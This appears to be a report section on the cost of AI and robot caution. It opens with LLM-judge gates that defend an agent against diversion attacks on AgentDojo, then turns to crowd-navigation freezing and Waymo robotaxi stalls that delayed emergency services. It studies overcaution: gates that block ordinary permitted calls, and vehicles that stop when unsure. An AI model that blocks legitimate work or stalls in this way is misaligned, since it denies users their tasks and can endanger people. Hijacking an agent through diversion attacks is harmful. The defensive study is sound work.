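The gates for airline tasks apply exact rules, but applying many policies requires judging what a call means. Ray tested gates that use a language model to make that judgement. The agent was qwen2.5:7b, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and repeated them with a strict gate and with a lighter one.

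| | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The lighter gate reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

About four fifths of the tasks lost under the strict gate involved office work such as email and calendars, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. In these episodes, which made up 560 of the 949, the gate blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the banking episodes, it blocked 91% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 12 to none, while task success fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls that a gate blocks is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces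 task success.

Completing fewer tasks did not guarantee safety either. Ray tried Gemma-2-9B as the judge on the banking tasks. At the setting that blocked the most calls, task success fell from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 episodes with and without the strict gate and compared each pair. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. With the lighter gate the counts were 29 and 22, so it prevented only seven more successful attacks than it created. Researchers can't predict these effects from records of an agent running without a gate, so Ray argues for repeating whole episodes.

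In a separate test, Ray set the judges' thresholds to meet a target for missed violations. The 23 judges, which included several commercial models, scored 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones. At a target of 5%, the thresholds made every judge block every instruction.

The gate blocked everything because there were too few harmful examples to set a threshold. With n harmful examples, the method multiplies n + 1 by the target, rounds down to get k, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score of those examples. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything. Ray used half of the 35 harmful examples for calibration, which is at most 18, so at a 5% target k was at most 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. The gate would have blocked every instruction even with a perfect judge, whereas 19 harmful calibration examples would have been enough to set a threshold. But having a threshold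 did not make the gate useful. At a 10% target, the gate with Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

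## What has been seen in crowds and on public roads

### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a crowded room may stop halfway because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. Their definition also covers robots that make needless detours.

Planners at the time typically predicted each pedestrian separately. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps walking at their present velocity, so a small error in velocity becomes a large error in position a few seconds later. Suppose people are walking side by side, 2 metres apart, and the planner's estimate of each person's velocity is accurate to within 0.3 metres per second. After t seconds, each person could be up to 0.3t metres to either side of the predicted position. If the robot has to avoid all of these positions,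 the gap between two neighbours closes after 3.3 seconds, or sooner counting the width of their bodies. A robot that needs five seconds to reach the gap finds no path, even though the gap will probably still be there.

Trautman and Krause concluded that the problem has little to do with individual predictions or their uncertainty, so predicting each person's path more accurately doesn't solve it. In a dense crowd, even an exact forecast of where everyone would walk if the robot were absent may leave no gap wide enough for the robot. Such a forecast leaves out how people make room for one another, so *Unfreezing the Robot* predicts the movements of the robot and the people together.

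The joint model starts with a probability for each agent's path, counting the robot as one of the agents. It multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they meet, so combinations of paths that collide become improbable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path and repeats the calculation with new observations. If a pedestrian would have to move only slightly to let the robot through, a combination in which both give way can be the most probable one. The robot then has a path that separate predictions had ruled out.

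A planner that prepares for the worst case needs only an assumed limit on how people can move, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. Planners that use predictions can move more freely, but they rely on people to behave as the model expects, and their collision constraints may fail when someone does not.

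### Trials among real people

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the joint model in a university cafeteria over about three months. The robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while five to thirty people got their lunch. The team attempted about 800 runs and completed 488. They compared the basic joint model, a version that allowed for several possible destinations, a planner that ignored cooperation, a simple reactive planner and a human steering by remote control.

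At densities near one person per square metre, the version with several destinations performed about as well as the human operators. The planner that expected no cooperation from people behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version, and more than twice as often as the basic joint model. The reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

For safety, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which Trautman and colleagues think probably influenced the crowd. The planner also used destinations learned beforehand from recordings of the same cafeteria. People can make room only for a robot they notice, and the first version was nearly invisible in the crowd, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

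A robot can also stall when safe paths are available. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) reports a planner that had no collisions in 300 trials but timed out more often as crowds became denser, with timeouts rising from 7% to 59% of trials. Its scoring favoured paths with little forward progress, so the robot waited for the crowd to clear. A baseline planner that ignored where people were heading succeeded in 78% of trials in sparse crowds and 18% in dense ones, where most of its failures were collisions. If every trial without a collision or timeout was a success, the cautious planner reached its goal in 41% of the densest trials, which made it more likely to arrive than the baseline as well as safer.

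In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot that aligns itself with the flow of the crowd made 20 trips through a busy science museum, often past about ten people, with no collisions or freezing. A supervisor held its handle throughout, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, then waits for an answer. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

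The checks caused few problems at first. Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that signals began to fail around noon, but requests for confirmation did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. Remote workers then took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and crews retrieved it after the rest. Waymo attributes some of the stops to congestion, other drivers'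 behaviour and ordinary traffic, but doesn't give a number for each cause.

The cautious rule alone does not explain the stalls, since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A confirmation check causes little delay if someone answers quickly, but during a power cut many cars send requests at once. When requests arrive faster than the remote workers can answer them, the queue grows and each new car waits longer. Waymo had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He said such cars often stop and request help in uncertain situations, but the number of cars involved had overwhelmed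 the people answering.

Some robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

These cars were waiting for a person to answer, not caught in the undesired equilibria that safety filters can create. Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This suggests that much of the waiting was avoidable, provided the cars cross just as safely with fewer checks. Waymo's answer to the regulator includes no crash figures that would show whether they do.

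### Gridlock and emergency scenes

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had got stuck in travel lanes, stopping traffic and trapping city shuttles.

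The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off when the traffic cleared, while others had run out of charge while idling and were towed. Only cars that stopped because their software found no acceptable move would be evidence of a trade-off between safety and progress. Cars that failed because of an empty battery or sat in the same jam as human drivers would not. Neither Waymo nor the mayor said how many cars stopped because of their software. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that some did, and that when the first car in a line stops because its software can't find a move, the ones behind it stop too.

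Some of Waymo's cars showed too little caution that weekend. At least two drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

Four days after the gridlock, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It did not blame excessive caution. A car that fails to recognise an emergency scene may drive into it, which is a safety failure, or stop in the way, so better recognition could improve both safety and progress.

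The same weakness appeared in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had already banned the cars from its freeways, and that one had tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

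A stopped car can harm people by being in the way, even though it hits nothing. SFCTA found that during the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

Stopping can also contribute to collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a cyclist who crossed against a red light and hit a Waymo car that had stopped for no clear reason. The crash might not have happened if the car had kept moving. In another case, a Waymo car in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and the vehicle behind ran into the Waymo.

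"Stop when unsure" is therefore a safe rule only where a stopped car does no harm. Pulling over is often better than stopping in traffic, and Waymo told its cars to do this when it suspended service during the power cut. But to pull over, a car has to keep driving while it is unsure.

Regulators can also limit how long a vehicle may block the way. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, describes a state rule that penalises companies whose cars stay in the way for more than 30 minutes. The deadline makes getting out of the way a safety property, but 30 minutes is still a long time to delay an ambulance.

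A Tesla robotaxi in Austin, by contrast, got moving again in August 2026 by driving through flexible posts it should have avoided. It had mistakenly turned into a corner that the posts had closed to traffic since at least February 2024. A passenger's video, described in The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, shows the car creeping forward, reversing, creeping forward again and then driving through the posts. Tesla does not disclose how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or a person chose to push through.

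Remote help carries its own risks. In July 2025, a remote operator drove another Tesla robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence after the car's safety monitor asked for help, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

### The dispute over cautious stopping

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo defended its record by saying its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Its product director said the scale of the power cut, combined with the system's "cautious approach" to dark traffic signals, had presented a unique challenge, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo also apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for communicating poorly with the city.

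Emergency services have complained about the time they lose dealing with stuck cars. During the power cut, the city's dispatch centre called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Even when firefighters get through, a remote worker cannot always move the car, so the firefighters may have to move it themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said this made them "default roadside assistance". Even if Waymo's crash statistics are correct, they do not rebut this complaint, because they do not include patients whose ambulances arrive late.

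Nobody outside the companies can say how often robotaxis stall per mile driven. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of robotaxi interference that year, but Waymo and its then rival Cruise did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Waymo also withheld its count of stops during the power cut at first. It later released the figure of 1,593, but without the miles driven or a count of how often human drivers stood still for two minutes on the same streets. Waymo still treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential.

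Most known incidents are ones that someone filmed or reported, and pictures can mislead. Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown* noted that, after the power cut, social media posts mixed cars stuck at junctions with cars that Waymo had told to park at the roadside. Stops that prevented a collision are less likely to attract attention, so public reports don't measure how much safety the caution provides.
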